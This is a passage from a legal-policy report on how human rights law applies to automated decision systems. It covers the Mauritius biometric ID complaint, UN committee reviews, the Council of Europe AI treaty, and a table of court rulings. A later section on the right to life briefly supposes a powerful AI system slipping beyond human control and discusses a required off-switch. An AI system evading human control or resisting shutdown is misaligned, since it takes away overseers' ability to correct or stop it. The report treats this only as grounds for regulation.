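The Supreme Court of Mauritius held that keeping the fingerprints in a national database was unconstitutional. The government scrapped the database but still required the card to store fingerprints. Madhewoo appealed to the Privy Council in London, the country's final court of appeal, which gave its judgment in 2016. With no national remedy left, he turned to the Human Rights Committee. In *UN Human Rights Committee holds that the Mauritius ID Card Scheme*, his lawyer, Weatherby (2021), argued that the card was worse than the database because someone with a simple device could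 read it without the holder noticing.

The Committee found that storing Madhewoo's fingerprints on a card would be an arbitrary interference with his privacy under Article 17 of the Covenant. Power Law Africa's *Human Rights Committee finds Mauritian biometric identity scheme violates right to privacy* gives two main reasons. First, the government wanted to prevent identity fraud but had not explained how fingerprints on individual cards would do so. (Without a central database, for example, officials would find it hard to discover that someone had already obtained a card under another name.)

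The second reason was a lack of safeguards. The Committee considered it essential to have clear and detailed rules on:

- how long the authorities may keep the data, and how they store and use them
- when third parties may have access
- how the authorities protect the data from tampering and disclosure
- how they destroy the data.

The government had provided too little information about how it protected the data on the cards for the Committee to conclude that the guarantees against abuse were sufficient. The Dutch and Russian governments' silence had counted against them in much the same way.

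The Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2021) include two dissents. Shuichi Furuya thought Madhewoo was not a victim, because nobody had taken his fingerprints or accused him of breaking the law. Gentian Zyberi objected that the majority had barely explained why the storage was arbitrary and had given states no examples of good practice. Zyberi's objection is serious because the Committee's influence depends on its reasoning. From the decision, a government designing a biometric card would learn which subjects its rules must cover, but not how strict they need to be.

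The Committee asked Mauritius to give Madhewoo sufficient guarantees against misuse, review its grounds for keeping fingerprints on cards, prevent similar violations, and report back within 180 days. It did not tell the government to abolish the cards. Weatherby goes further, saying that the scheme does not achieve its aim of combating fraud. A government that could explain the benefit and adopt proper safeguards might still be able to keep such a scheme.

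The Supreme Court of Mauritius made the biggest change to the system, ending the central database, before the UN complaint. The Committee did not have to consider a risk score or an automated decision, but its list of safeguards would help someone challenge a government that keeps biometric data for facial recognition.

### Reviews of the Netherlands and Britain

In September 2025 the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights reviewed the Netherlands. In its *Concluding observations on the seventh periodic report* (2025), the committee criticised the government for not fully preventing or addressing racism and socioeconomic discrimination in the benefits system, including discrimination through automated risk profiling to detect fraud. It recommended stronger oversight and measures to stop such tools from reproducing discrimination.

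The Committee did not name a particular system, so its effect is hard to trace. The best-known Dutch systems, including SyRI and the student grant profile, were already gone, largely because of a lawsuit and journalists' investigations, so their end cannot be attributed to the Committee. The wider problem seems to have continued. NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026) reported in May 2026 that a commission had called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

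A Dutch benefit claimant cannot complain to this Committee, because the Netherlands has not ratified the protocol that allows such complaints. The Committee again urged it to ratify, recalling its 2010 and 2017 recommendations on applying the treaty domestically. It also recommended prohibiting discrimination based on socioeconomic status, which would help people whom fraud models flag because they are poor.

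The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination reviewed Britain in August 2024. According to its minutes, one member asked what the government had done to apply the recommendation on racial profiling, including to algorithms. In its conclusions, the Committee (2024) expressed concern about the effects of biometric surveillance on ethnic minorities and asked Britain to adopt laws or other measures to ensure that police use of AI and facial recognition complied with human rights.

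The Committee set a slower timetable for follow-up on AI than on some other issues. Human Rights Tracker's *CERD concluding observations 2024, paragraph 65* (2024) shows that Britain had to report within a year on protest rights, counter-terrorism and the Windrush scandal, in which the government treated long-settled Caribbean migrants as illegal immigrants. The Committee called the recommendations that include AI particularly important, but asked for details only in the next full report (Human Rights Tracker, *CERD concluding observations 2024, paragraph 66*, 2024).

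London's police published a clearer facial recognition policy the month after the review, but had begun work on it months earlier. The British government has since planned a statute that includes independent testing for bias, which would meet part of the recommendation. Campaigners and the national equality watchdog had also pressed for tighter limits, so it is hard to tell how much the Committee contributed.

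In 2024 the Human Rights Committee urged Britain to include strict safeguards and oversight in a data protection bill (Human Rights Tracker, *ICCPR concluding observations 2024, paragraph 51*, 2024). That bill lapsed before the general election, and Parliament later moved in the opposite direction by passing another law that relaxed the general prohibition on automated decisions.

### Whether the committees make a difference

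Critics of human rights law point to its weak enforcement, and there is plenty of evidence for this in the committees' record. Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, also discusses the concern that governments and companies may treat good scores on official indicators as proof that they respect rights. For example, an authority could publish an impact assessment for every AI system without changing any of the systems.

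Delay is just as serious a problem when complaints concern technology. In March 2026 a working group of the Human Rights Committee presented draft decisions on 42 complaints, some dating from 2017, according to UN Geneva (2026). A police force could replace its software more than once in nine years, so by the time a decision arrives, the government may be able to say it no longer uses the system.

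Defenders answer that the committees have their main effect through national courts and parliaments. Su argues that human rights law gives contested words such as "fairness" and "equality" a more settled meaning, and that common standards make it harder for companies to exploit differences between countries. There is some evidence that the committees have influenced legislation. The preamble to the EU's AI Act cites the general comment on children's digital rights, and *Mapping the global impact of UNCRC General comment No. 25* (Sylwander, 2026) examines that comment's influence worldwide. The EU has also banned online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know to be children. The ban is narrower than the Committee recommended, and legislators may have had other reasons for adopting it.

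A non-binding text can shape a binding law, as the defenders say, but none of the changes to Dutch or British systems clearly began with a committee. The committees may matter more where people cannot take a complaint to an international court. Russia left the European Convention in 2022 but remains bound by the Covenant, and it accepted the Human Rights Committee's complaints procedure in 1991. So a protester identified by Moscow's cameras today should still be able to complain to the Committee, although a decision could take years and the Russian government might ignore it.

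## The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

The UN committees apply treaties that do not mention AI, but in May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted one devoted to it, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Governments that join must document AI systems, look for possible harm in advance and give people enough information to contest a decision. But the treaty creates no new human rights, lets each government decide how to deal with private companies, and sets up no court. By late November 2026 only the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina had ratified it, and it was not yet in force.

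### What governments have to do

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its main duties fall into five groups:

- General obligations: governments must keep the use of AI consistent with their existing human rights obligations, and try to prevent it from undermining courts and democratic processes.
- Principles: they must give effect to dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation.
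- Remedies: people whose rights an AI system violates must be able to complain and to contest decisions.
- Risk and impact management: governments must ensure that someone assesses the risks of AI systems and reduces them.
- Oversight: each country needs an independent body to check compliance, and must report to a conference of all the parties.

Most of the treaty's articles require governments to "adopt or maintain" measures. In its Explanatory Report, the Council of Europe (2024) explains that existing laws can be enough, including general ones on data protection and discrimination, and that guidance or case law may also count. A government must first check whether its existing rules work for AI. If it concludes that they do, it can ratify the treaty without changing anything.

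The drafters intended this flexibility. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a 2020 feasibility study, which considered a framework convention as an alternative to a more detailed treaty. The study gave three reasons for a framework convention: detailed rules might be premature, they might obstruct innovation, and governments would more readily accept broad principles.

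### The rights that negotiators deleted

The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report states that no provision of the treaty is "intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations", but it also mentions "specific new obligations" in the articles on remedies. The most likely explanation is that the treaty requires some new steps for securing existing rights. For example, a claimant already has a right to an effective remedy under the European Convention on Human Rights, and the AI treaty also requires her government to ensure that the AI system is documented so that she can use that right.

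The first draft, from June 2022, went much further. Stoyanova found that it gave people affected by AI several AI-specific rights: to see relevant records, to have a human review, and to know when they were dealing with an AI system. Campaigners for an international AI bill of rights still want something like the right to human review. A July 2023 draft dropped most of these rights. It kept the right to know, along with the option of dealing with a human where appropriate, but the final text includes neither. Governments must now only "seek to ensure" that people learn they are dealing with a machine, where the context makes this appropriate.

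Critics said that involving countries outside the Council of Europe, such as the United States, weakened the safeguards and led to campaign groups being excluded from the drafting. Their claim is hard to verify because the Council keeps governments' negotiating positions confidential.

### Contesting a decision

Article 14 applies to AI systems that could significantly affect human rights. Governments must ensure that relevant information about these systems is documented and given to the bodies authorised to see it. The people affected must also receive it, but only "where appropriate and applicable". The information must be enough for them to contest a decision and, in some cases, the use of the system itself.

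The article covers decisions that a system has made or "substantially informed". The EU's rule on automated decisions is narrower and applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. In the invented city, a woman who loses her benefit after an inspector's visit could argue that the risk score substantially informed the decision, since nobody would have visited her without it. The city would reply that it relied on what the inspector found. The treaty does not settle this argument, because it leaves the definition of "substantially informed" to governments. A defendant like Eric Loomis in Wisconsin would face a similar problem if the judge said afterwards that the score had made no difference.

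Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards when AI significantly affects someone's rights. The Council of Europe gives human review as an example, and adds that reviewers should, where appropriate, have the necessary competence, training and authority. It does not mention letting people submit new evidence, although South African grant applicants' inability to do so was a main reason the appeals process failed them.

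### Looking for harm in advance

Article 16 is probably the treaty's most valuable part. Governments must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights. Assessors must consider how severe and likely the harm is, record their findings and keep monitoring the system while it is in use. Where appropriate, they must consider the views of people whose rights are at stake, and developers must test the system before its first use and after significant changes.

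Under such a rule, the invented city would have to check before the first visit whether its score might single out people born abroad. It would also have to check the results, which could show that people born abroad were far more likely to be visited than other claimants. In the Dutch student grant case, more than ten years passed before journalists exposed a similar pattern.

However, like the EU's AI Act, the treaty might not have covered the student grant profile. Under the treaty's definition, an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate an output. The Council of Europe contrasts this with simpler software that follows rules written solely by people, and the profile was probably software of this simpler kind.

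The Council of Europe has also developed a method for these assessments, called HUDERIA. The committee that drafted the treaty adopted the legally non-binding method on 28 November 2024, according to the registry of the European Court of Human Rights. Assessors examine the context in which a system will operate, consult the people it may affect, estimate the severity and likelihood of harm, and plan how to reduce it. Ukraine's digital ministry intends to introduce the method, according to The Gaze's *Ukraine Signs Council of Europe’s Groundbreaking AI Convention*. Other governments can join the treaty and use a less demanding method.

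Governments must also consider a ban or moratorium on any use of AI that they regard as incompatible with human rights. The treaty itself does not ban any use of AI, since each government decides which uses are incompatible.

### The choice over private companies

The treaty's first draft covered both public authorities and companies. The final version applies in full only to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that scores benefit claimants for a city. Under Article 3, a government must also "address risks and impacts" from other companies' AI. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones. It can change its declaration at any time.

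The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl, lists three such declarations under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which it does not name. The EU will also apply the principles and obligations to companies, and declared that it would do so by implementing its AI Act and that other EU laws might contribute.

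The EU's declaration therefore gives companies no duties beyond those in EU law. Stoyanova notes that when EU governments approved the signature, they decided to implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU legislation. A rental applicant whom a private landlord rejects because of a risk score cannot sue the landlord under the treaty, so she would still have to rely on those laws.

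The AI Act is much more specific than the treaty. It bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as searching for missing people. Before using most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, public authorities must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes whom the system may harm, how people will oversee it and what the authority will do if something goes wrong. Banks that use AI to assess individuals' creditworthiness must do the same. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. But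 in July 2026, two months after ratifying the treaty, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and so delayed much of the law through which it had promised to apply the treaty to companies. Those duties will now apply from December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### The national security exclusion

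Governments need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security interests, whether a public agency or a company carries them out. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights.

The Council of Europe stresses that the AI treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and that national security activities must still comply with other human rights treaties. Suppose police use a camera network to look for burglars, and the security service uses it to look for foreign spies. The government must apply the AI treaty's rules on risk assessment and documentation to the search for burglars, but not to the search for spies. The European Convention on Human Rights, from 1950, covers more state surveillance than the 2024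 AI treaty because its Article 8 requires both searches to pass the legality and proportionality tests.

### No court and no individual complaints

Nobody can bring a case under the AI treaty at the European Court of Human Rights. Governments that disagree about what the treaty means must settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty gives individuals no way to complain to an international body, even one with powers as limited as those of the UN Human Rights Committee.

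A Conference of the Parties will monitor how governments carry out the treaty. Its members represent those same governments, whereas the UN's treaty bodies consist of independent experts. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, but its recommendations will not be binding. It has no fixed timetable for meetings.

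Closer supervision has to come from within each country. Article 26 requires at least one oversight body that acts independently and has the necessary powers, expertise and resources. The Council of Europe accepts that this body may be part of a government agency that supervises AI, provided it is sufficiently independent in practice.

The treaty may still influence the Strasbourg judges' rulings indirectly. Stoyanova points out that they regularly consult other treaties when interpreting the European Convention on Human Rights, and she argues that the AI treaty's principles could help them develop more precise standards. For example, a benefit claimant could argue that Article 8 of the Convention required her government to assess the risks before scoring her, and cite Article 16 of the AI treaty in support. The judges would be free to disagree, but if they accepted the argument, she would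 win under the Convention's existing right to privacy, which they would have used the new treaty to interpret.

### Two ratifications out of five

When Albania signed on 15 June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories. Fifteen are Council of Europe member states, and the others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. A government becomes bound only by ratifying the treaty, which enters into force a little over three months after the fifth ratification. At least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states.

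The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU's ratification does not count towards the required three from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member.

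On 28 October, Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first member state to ratify the treaty, according to the October list in the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The November list included no other ratifications by the 26th, so the treaty needed three more, at least two of them from member states. If the last of these came in January 2027, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May.

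Some accounts wrongly describe the treaty as in force or about to be. According to an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), a post on the website of the AI auditing company BABL AI, Britain, France and Norway had ratified the treaty and it would enter into force that November. In the database on Overheid.nl, however, Britain and Norway have signed but not ratified, and France has not signed separately from the EU.

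### How much the treaty adds

Supporters see the treaty as a way to fill gaps. MIA's *North Macedonia signs CoE Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as complementing existing human rights standards where technology has moved faster than the law. Stoyanova argues that it imposes positive obligations on governments to prevent harm, including harm caused by companies, and that abstract duties are not necessarily weak.

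The court cases support the argument for acting early, because litigation could do little until a system was in use and someone had learned enough about it to sue. A duty to look for problems in advance applies even if no victim has discovered them.

Critics argue that the treaty restates existing duties and adds exceptions. They are largely right about the duties in the EU and Britain, where data protection law already requires risk assessments for many systems. Britain's equality duty also requires public authorities to consider discrimination. The exceptions are less harmful than they may appear, because Article 21 preserves all existing rights. A government that excludes national security from the AI treaty therefore gains no exemption from the European Convention on Human Rights.

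The treaty could matter more in countries with weaker laws, but its effect depends largely on how seriously governments take it. A government that wants to do little can interpret terms such as "significantly affect" narrowly and rely on existing measures, and the treaty gives no court the power to overrule it. Switzerland has not ratified the treaty yet, but its government is basing its approach to AI regulation on it and plans an inventory of where public authorities use AI and what the risks are, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). The inventory would help people who do not know that an authority has scored them. To challenge a score in court, they would still need rights under national law, so a government that joins the treaty may also have to pass a new statute.

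## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The Council of Europe's AI treaty is not yet in force, so people who challenge an automated system still depend on older rights and on statutes. Of the cases below, only the claims in London and Wisconsin failed outright. But courts abolished just two systems, SyRI and the central fingerprint database in Mauritius. In most of the other cases, the authority or company could keep using the technology if it improved its rules, checks or explanations.

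| Case | Which right did the work? | What changed? | What stayed as it was? | Did anyone need a technology-specific law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI, Netherlands (2020) | Privacy, through proportionality | The government abandoned the system | The secret model and the power to share files | Only to restart it |
| Facial recognition, South Wales (2020) | Privacy, through the legality test, with data protection law and the equality duty | The police needed clearer rules and a bias check | The power to scan crowds | No |
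| Facial recognition, Moscow (2023) | Privacy and freedom of expression | Russia had to pay compensation | The camera network | Not to win |
| Facial recognition, London (2026) | None | The police had already rewritten their policy | The power to scan crowds | No |
| Air passengers, EU (2022) | Privacy and data protection | Governments may not use self-learning criteria | The screening of flights into and out of the EU | For the ban on self-learning criteria |
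| Police data analysis, Germany (2023) | Informational self-determination | Hesse needed a new law and Hamburg lost its power | The ability to link police files | Only to continue |
| SCHUFA, EU (2023) | Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation | Credit bureaus need an exception if lenders rely strongly on their scores | Credit scoring | Yes |
| Dun & Bradstreet, EU (2025) | The right to an explanation under the same Regulation | Companies must explain automated decisions | The freedom to refuse a customer | Yes |
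| Uber, Netherlands (2026) | Article 22 | The regulator imposed a fine, which Uber has appealed | The removal of drivers with low ratings, if a person decides | Yes |
| Student grants, Netherlands (2024) | Equality | The agency could not use its evidence, and the government promised repayments | Home visits | No |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Data protection and equality | The regulator found the use of nationality unlawful | Other data-driven fraud profiling | No |
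| Meta's job advertisements (2025) | Equality | Two public bodies made non-binding findings | Meta's freedom to reject them | No |
| Sentencing, Wisconsin (2016) | None | Judges must receive warnings | The secret formula | No |
| Teacher ratings, Houston (2017) | Due process | The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not test | The secret formula | No |
| Teacher postings, Italy (2019), and subsidies, Greece (2024) | The duty to give reasons | Authorities must be able to explain automated results | The freedom to use algorithms | No |
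| Welfare grants, South Africa (2025) | Social assistance, with equality and dignity | A court ordered fairer checks and appeals, but the government has appealed | The value of the grant | Not to win |
| Identity cards, Mauritius (2021) | Privacy | A UN committee asked for safeguards | The card | No |

People who challenged a public authority did not need a law about the technology to win, except on one point, self-learning criteria. The three cases that depended on such a law throughout all involved companies.

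### The Council of Europe's survey

Well-known cases are often ones that claimants won, so they may be a poor guide to how courts usually rule. The Council of Europe's *Table of domestic caselaw* (2025) offers a broader sample of 19 rulings and decisions, which governments reported in a questionnaire. Seven come from France, six from the Netherlands, two from Italy, and one each from Czechia, Greece, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The Czech entry is a copyright dispute over an AI-generated image. In the other 18, the deciding body stopped, limited or found fault with a system 12 times and allowed it six times.

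The 12 include SyRI, the South Wales case and the Dutch student grants, as well as five less familiar rulings:

- In 2020 a court in Marseille annulled a trial of facial recognition for controlling access to two high schools. The regional government had not shown that the trial served a public interest, or that badges and ordinary cameras would not have been enough.
- In 2021 Italy's Supreme Court held that people could not validly consent to a web platform's ratings of their reputation, because the algorithm was too opaque for them to understand how it used their data.
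- An appeal court in The Hague ruled on a score that Rotterdam police used to mark people as safety risks, which exposed them to searches without any immediate suspicion. The aim was acceptable, but the law was not specific enough.
- In 2022 France's Constitutional Council allowed police to use camera drones, but struck down some provisions and ruled out facial recognition.
- In 2024 Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court rejected a police power in Lucerne to photograph number plates and passengers without targeting anyone in particular. The law set no sufficiently clear limits on collecting and keeping the data.

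A better-drafted law might make the Rotterdam searches or the Lucerne cameras lawful. The Marseille region faced a harder problem, because it would have had to explain why a school needed facial recognition at all.

Five of the six approvals came from France. They cover police drones, police photographs suitable for facial recognition, AI analysis of security cameras at the 2024 Olympics, software for searching recorded video, and a database for developing a tool to estimate injury compensation. In the sixth, a Dutch court let the University of Amsterdam monitor students through their webcams during online exams in the pandemic. Outside France, 10 of the 11 entries went against the system.

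That contrast may reflect which cases governments chose to report rather than how strict their judges are. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of replies to the questionnaire to member States on human rights* (2025) names at least 16 states that answered, but only seven have entries in the table. Germany has none, so its constitutional court's ruling on police data analysis is missing. The table includes two entries that are not court rulings, the Dutch data protection authority's decision on childcare benefits and an opinion by France's Conseil d'État on a draft law for the Olympics. It does not include systems that nobody challenged.

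Twelve out of 18 is therefore not a success rate, but it does suggest that judges approve automated systems more often than the best-known cases imply.

### Why privacy comes up so often

Of the 18 entries, 14 involve privacy or data protection, five involve due process or transparency, and only two involve equality. Three entries fall into two of these groups. Counting South Wales under equality would make three, because the judges relied partly on the police's equality duty.

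A privacy claim is easier to start because a claimant need only point to the processing of her own data, while an equality claimant needs data about other people. Judges who have found a privacy violation may also see no need to rule on discrimination, as happened in SyRI. The subject matter also favors privacy claims, since seven of the entries concern policing or public security, and cameras record everyone who passes.

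All six approvals came in privacy cases, while both equality entries and all five on due process or transparency went against the system, so privacy is not necessarily the stronger claim. With so few cases, the most likely explanation is that people argue discrimination only after someone has gathered strong evidence of it, as journalists and statisticians did for the Dutch students.

The preference for privacy grounds affects what claimants get. An authority that loses on privacy usually has to write a clearer law or add safeguards, but it may never have to find out whether its system disadvantages a particular group.

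### Companies, secrecy and timing

Human rights law has been applied to governments far more often than to companies. In the Council of Europe's survey, 17 of the 18 relevant entries concern public bodies. The exception is the case of the Italian reputation platform, which the judges decided under data protection law. The claims involving SCHUFA, Uber and Meta also rested on statutes. A government that leaves companies unregulated may be violating its positive obligations, but none of these claimants tried to prove that.

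Secrecy has usually hurt the authority that relied on it. The Dutch, Russian and Mauritian governments all lost partly because they had not explained what they were doing. The University of Amsterdam, by contrast, could show a privacy assessment, encryption, restricted access to the recordings and a 30-day limit on keeping them. London's police had a published policy. Eric Loomis's case in Wisconsin is the main exception.

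Who sues also affects how much of a system the court reviews. Dutch judges refused to hear the claims of the two writers who challenged SyRI but let the campaign groups continue, and those groups could challenge the system as a whole. Edward Bridges complained about two deployments in Wales, so the judges weighed only their effect on him. Individual cases can still have wide consequences, as when the Dutch government decided to repay about 10,000 people after one student won.

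Some courts can act before a system harms anyone because they review the text of a law. The German judges, for example, struck down a power that Hamburg had never used. But an early challenge can also help the government. The Conseil d'État upheld the French compensation database partly because it was a two-year experiment that judges would not yet use. The same court lifted an order against a group of French municipalities because they had not switched on the facial recognition in their video software. Calling a system an experiment does not guarantee success in court, as the Marseille region found.

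### Teo's three mismatches

The human rights scholar Sue Anne Teo doubts that winning more of these cases would be enough. Teo (2022) argues in *How Artificial Intelligence Systems Challenge the Conceptual Foundations of the Human Rights Legal Framework* that the harms AI causes do not match the harms human rights law was built to address. They differ in saliency (how noticeable a harm is), temporality (how it develops over time), and causality (whether anyone can trace it to its source).

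SyRI is a good test of saliency because the claimants won even though the system notified nobody. In *AI and the Inner Sphere*, a master's thesis that builds on Teo's work, Soyol-Erdene (2026) objects that the judges concentrated on secrecy and the amount of data, and said much less about how people might change their behaviour if they suspect that the authorities are rating them. That is a fair criticism of the reasoning, but the claimants did not need the harm to be visible to win.

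*Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights* (Teo, 2025) borrows the term "slow violence" from writing on environmental justice to describe damage that builds up gradually. The South Wales case supports Teo's point about time, because the judges declined to add up small intrusions across a crowd, and the same approach could miss damage that accumulates over the years. If cameras scan a commuter twice a week for ten years, a judge who looks at each scan separately will find about 1,000 negligible intrusions and no serious one. But the ruling left room for a later court to take account of accumulation without a new right.

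The cases support Teo most strongly on causality. Loomis lost mainly because he could not show that the score had affected his sentence. Teo cites the disability rights activist Mia Ahlgren, who raises a similar problem in recruitment. A disabled applicant rejected at the first stage can't tell whether an algorithm was responsible, or whether her disability played a part. The duty to give reasons, as applied in Greece, partly avoids this problem because it does not depend on proof of causation.

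Teo (2025) goes further in *The Unbearable Likeness of Being* and questions the widespread assumption that existing rights can simply be carried over to new technology. AI systems classify people by their resemblance to others, and Teo argues that this treats them as means to an end in ways they did not choose. An explanation of a SCHUFA score would help a loan applicant find a mistake, but the bureau could still judge her by other people's behaviour, and none of the rulings gives her a right to prevent this.

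### A Swiss climate case as an answer

*Beyond the individual*, an article on AI's harm to society, makes the related criticism that EU law depends mainly on individuals to challenge harmful practices. They normally have to show that someone violated their rights or directly harmed them. Lawyers faced the same obstacle with climate change, which builds up over decades and has countless contributors, but in April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights allowed a climate case to proceed despite it.

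In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), four individuals and an association of more than 2,000 elderly women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. By 16 votes to one, the judges found a violation of Article 8, as JURIST's *ECHR rules Switzerland violated human rights in climate change case* (2024) reports. They also found unanimously that Switzerland had violated the right of access to a court.

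*Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*, a summary by the European Court of Human Rights, reports that the judges read the article on private and family life as including a right to effective state protection against the serious effects of climate change on people's lives, health and well-being. Switzerland had failed in its duty partly because it had not set an adequate limit on its national emissions, but the government could still choose how to reduce them.

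The four women lost their individual complaints because they did not meet the especially high threshold for counting as victims. The association succeeded under separate criteria. The judges created these for climate cases but kept the general rule that people cannot sue purely in the public interest.

The ruling weakens the claim that human rights law cannot handle diffuse or future harm, because the court read a duty to regulate into a 1950 provision that does not mention the environment. An association might try the same approach against a government that does nothing about, for example, AI systems that manipulate people on a large scale.

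An association suing over AI manipulation would have a harder case than the Swiss claimants. They could rely on broad scientific agreement about the causes and dangers of climate change, and on temperature goals that governments had accepted in a treaty. Judges could also compare Switzerland's emissions with its own targets. No comparable measure exists for how much manipulation a country's AI systems cause, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty leaves each government to decide which uses to ban. The judges also based the Swiss association's right to sue on the special features of climate change, so another association could not assume it would qualify.

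Compliance has been slow even with these advantages. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers considered Switzerland's measures insufficient and asked for another report in 2026.

### General-purpose models and autonomous agents

Most of the systems in these rulings did one job, such as matching faces or scoring claimants. None of the cases in the table or the survey decided whether a general-purpose model, which can write, program and hold conversations, had violated someone's human rights. The Czech dispute involved a generative model, OpenAI's DALL-E, but the question was whether the person who used it could claim authorship of the image. In November 2024 the registry of the European Court of Human Rights described case law on AI as "still in its initial stages".

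None of the cases concerned an autonomous agent, meaning software that plans and carries out a series of actions. If a city let an agent investigate benefit claimants by searching records and writing to their landlords, the city would still be responsible under existing law. But the legality test could be hard to pass, because the city might not know in advance which records the agent would consult.

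Lawsuits over harm from technology companies' products have relied on other areas of law. In March 2026 a court in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating consumer protection law on its social media and messaging services. Another ruling, in Los Angeles, was based partly on negligence. Neither ruling addressed constitutional rights, although they might encourage human rights litigation (Verfassungsblog, 2026). People who blame chatbots for worsening mental health crises have also sued AI developers for negligence and defective products (Yahoudai and Washington-Rothbaum, *When AI causes harm*, 2026).

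### Whether the right to life already requires governments to act

An even larger gap concerns catastrophic risk, such as the possibility that humans lose control of a powerful AI system. No ruling in the table or the survey deals with it. But Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that governments already have a duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Their argument runs as follows:

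1. The right to life obliges a state to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats from private companies.
2. The threat need not come from a human being. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a natural disaster, and the Human Rights Committee includes life-threatening diseases. An AI system beyond human control would count as well.
3. A state can be responsible for harm abroad that originates on its territory. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted this for environmental damage in 2017.
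4. The danger need not be imminent. The Human Rights Committee's 2019 general comment on the right to life covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody dies.
5. Under the precautionary principle, a state may not put off action against grave and irreversible harm merely because scientists are uncertain about the risk.

The argument is most vulnerable in its last two steps. In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights required a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person. A year earlier, it had noted that people challenging the renewal of a Swiss power station's licence had not shown that the station put them in specific, grave and imminent danger. Druzin and colleagues reply that so strict a test would make human rights law of little use against grave but uncertain dangers, and that the law has since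 changed.

The newer sources give them only limited help. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution for environmental damage and climate change, not for technology in general. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), it considered the danger that rising seas would pose to islanders within 10 to 15 years. It found violations of other rights, but not of the right to life.

Lawyers also disagree about what precaution requires. On a strong reading, developers would have to prove that a system is safe before releasing it. Druzin and colleagues find this logical because developers have most of the information, but acknowledge that it lacks sufficient international support. On a weak reading, precaution allows a government to restrict AI but doesn't require it to. That would help a government defend its rules against a trade complaint, but nobody could use it to force a government to act.

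The legal scholar John McGinnis objects that regulation would sacrifice benefits that are certain to avoid a danger that is speculative. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle who nonetheless accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The dispute then depends on whether extinction by AI is a serious enough possibility to belong in that category. Druzin and colleagues argue that it is, while accepting that scientists have reached no consensus on the risk.

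In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the rights to life and security, and use it to argue that a government could require an off-switch even for a future AI system with legal rights. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes the broader claim that governments may already be violating human rights law by failing to regulate AI adequately.

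A court could accept the general duty and still leave most of the choices to governments, as the Strasbourg judges did on climate policy. One government might require safety tests, and another might ban the most powerful systems. People worried about rights inflation, the alleged weakening of human rights as more claims are called human rights, might also object to stretching the right to life this far.

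The greatest practical difficulty is finding a court. Many of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. China has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the United States has ratified it but does not allow individuals to complain to the Human Rights Committee. Druzin and colleagues note that the right to life also binds states as customary law, whether or not they have joined a treaty, but that does not create a court to enforce it. A European association could take a case modelled on the Swiss one to Strasbourg, but only against members of the Council of Europe, most of which have little control over the companies building the most powerful systems.

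## Proposals for new rights, and Chile's experience with one

No global human rights treaty gives people a right to have a human make important decisions about them. Some lawyers want to create such a right. Others expect more from enforcing existing rights, or from judges who interpret them broadly. Chile offers some practical evidence of what happens when a country amends its constitution to address a new technology. Its 2021 amendment protects brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court applied the amendment to a headset that records brain signals.

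### What a right to a human decision would cover

The international lawyer Yuval Shany developed the most detailed proposal as a fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (Shany, 2025) would apply the right to decisions with significant consequences, such as those on immigration status, welfare benefits, job applications, credit and medical treatment, but not to trivial matters such as the contents of a social media feed.

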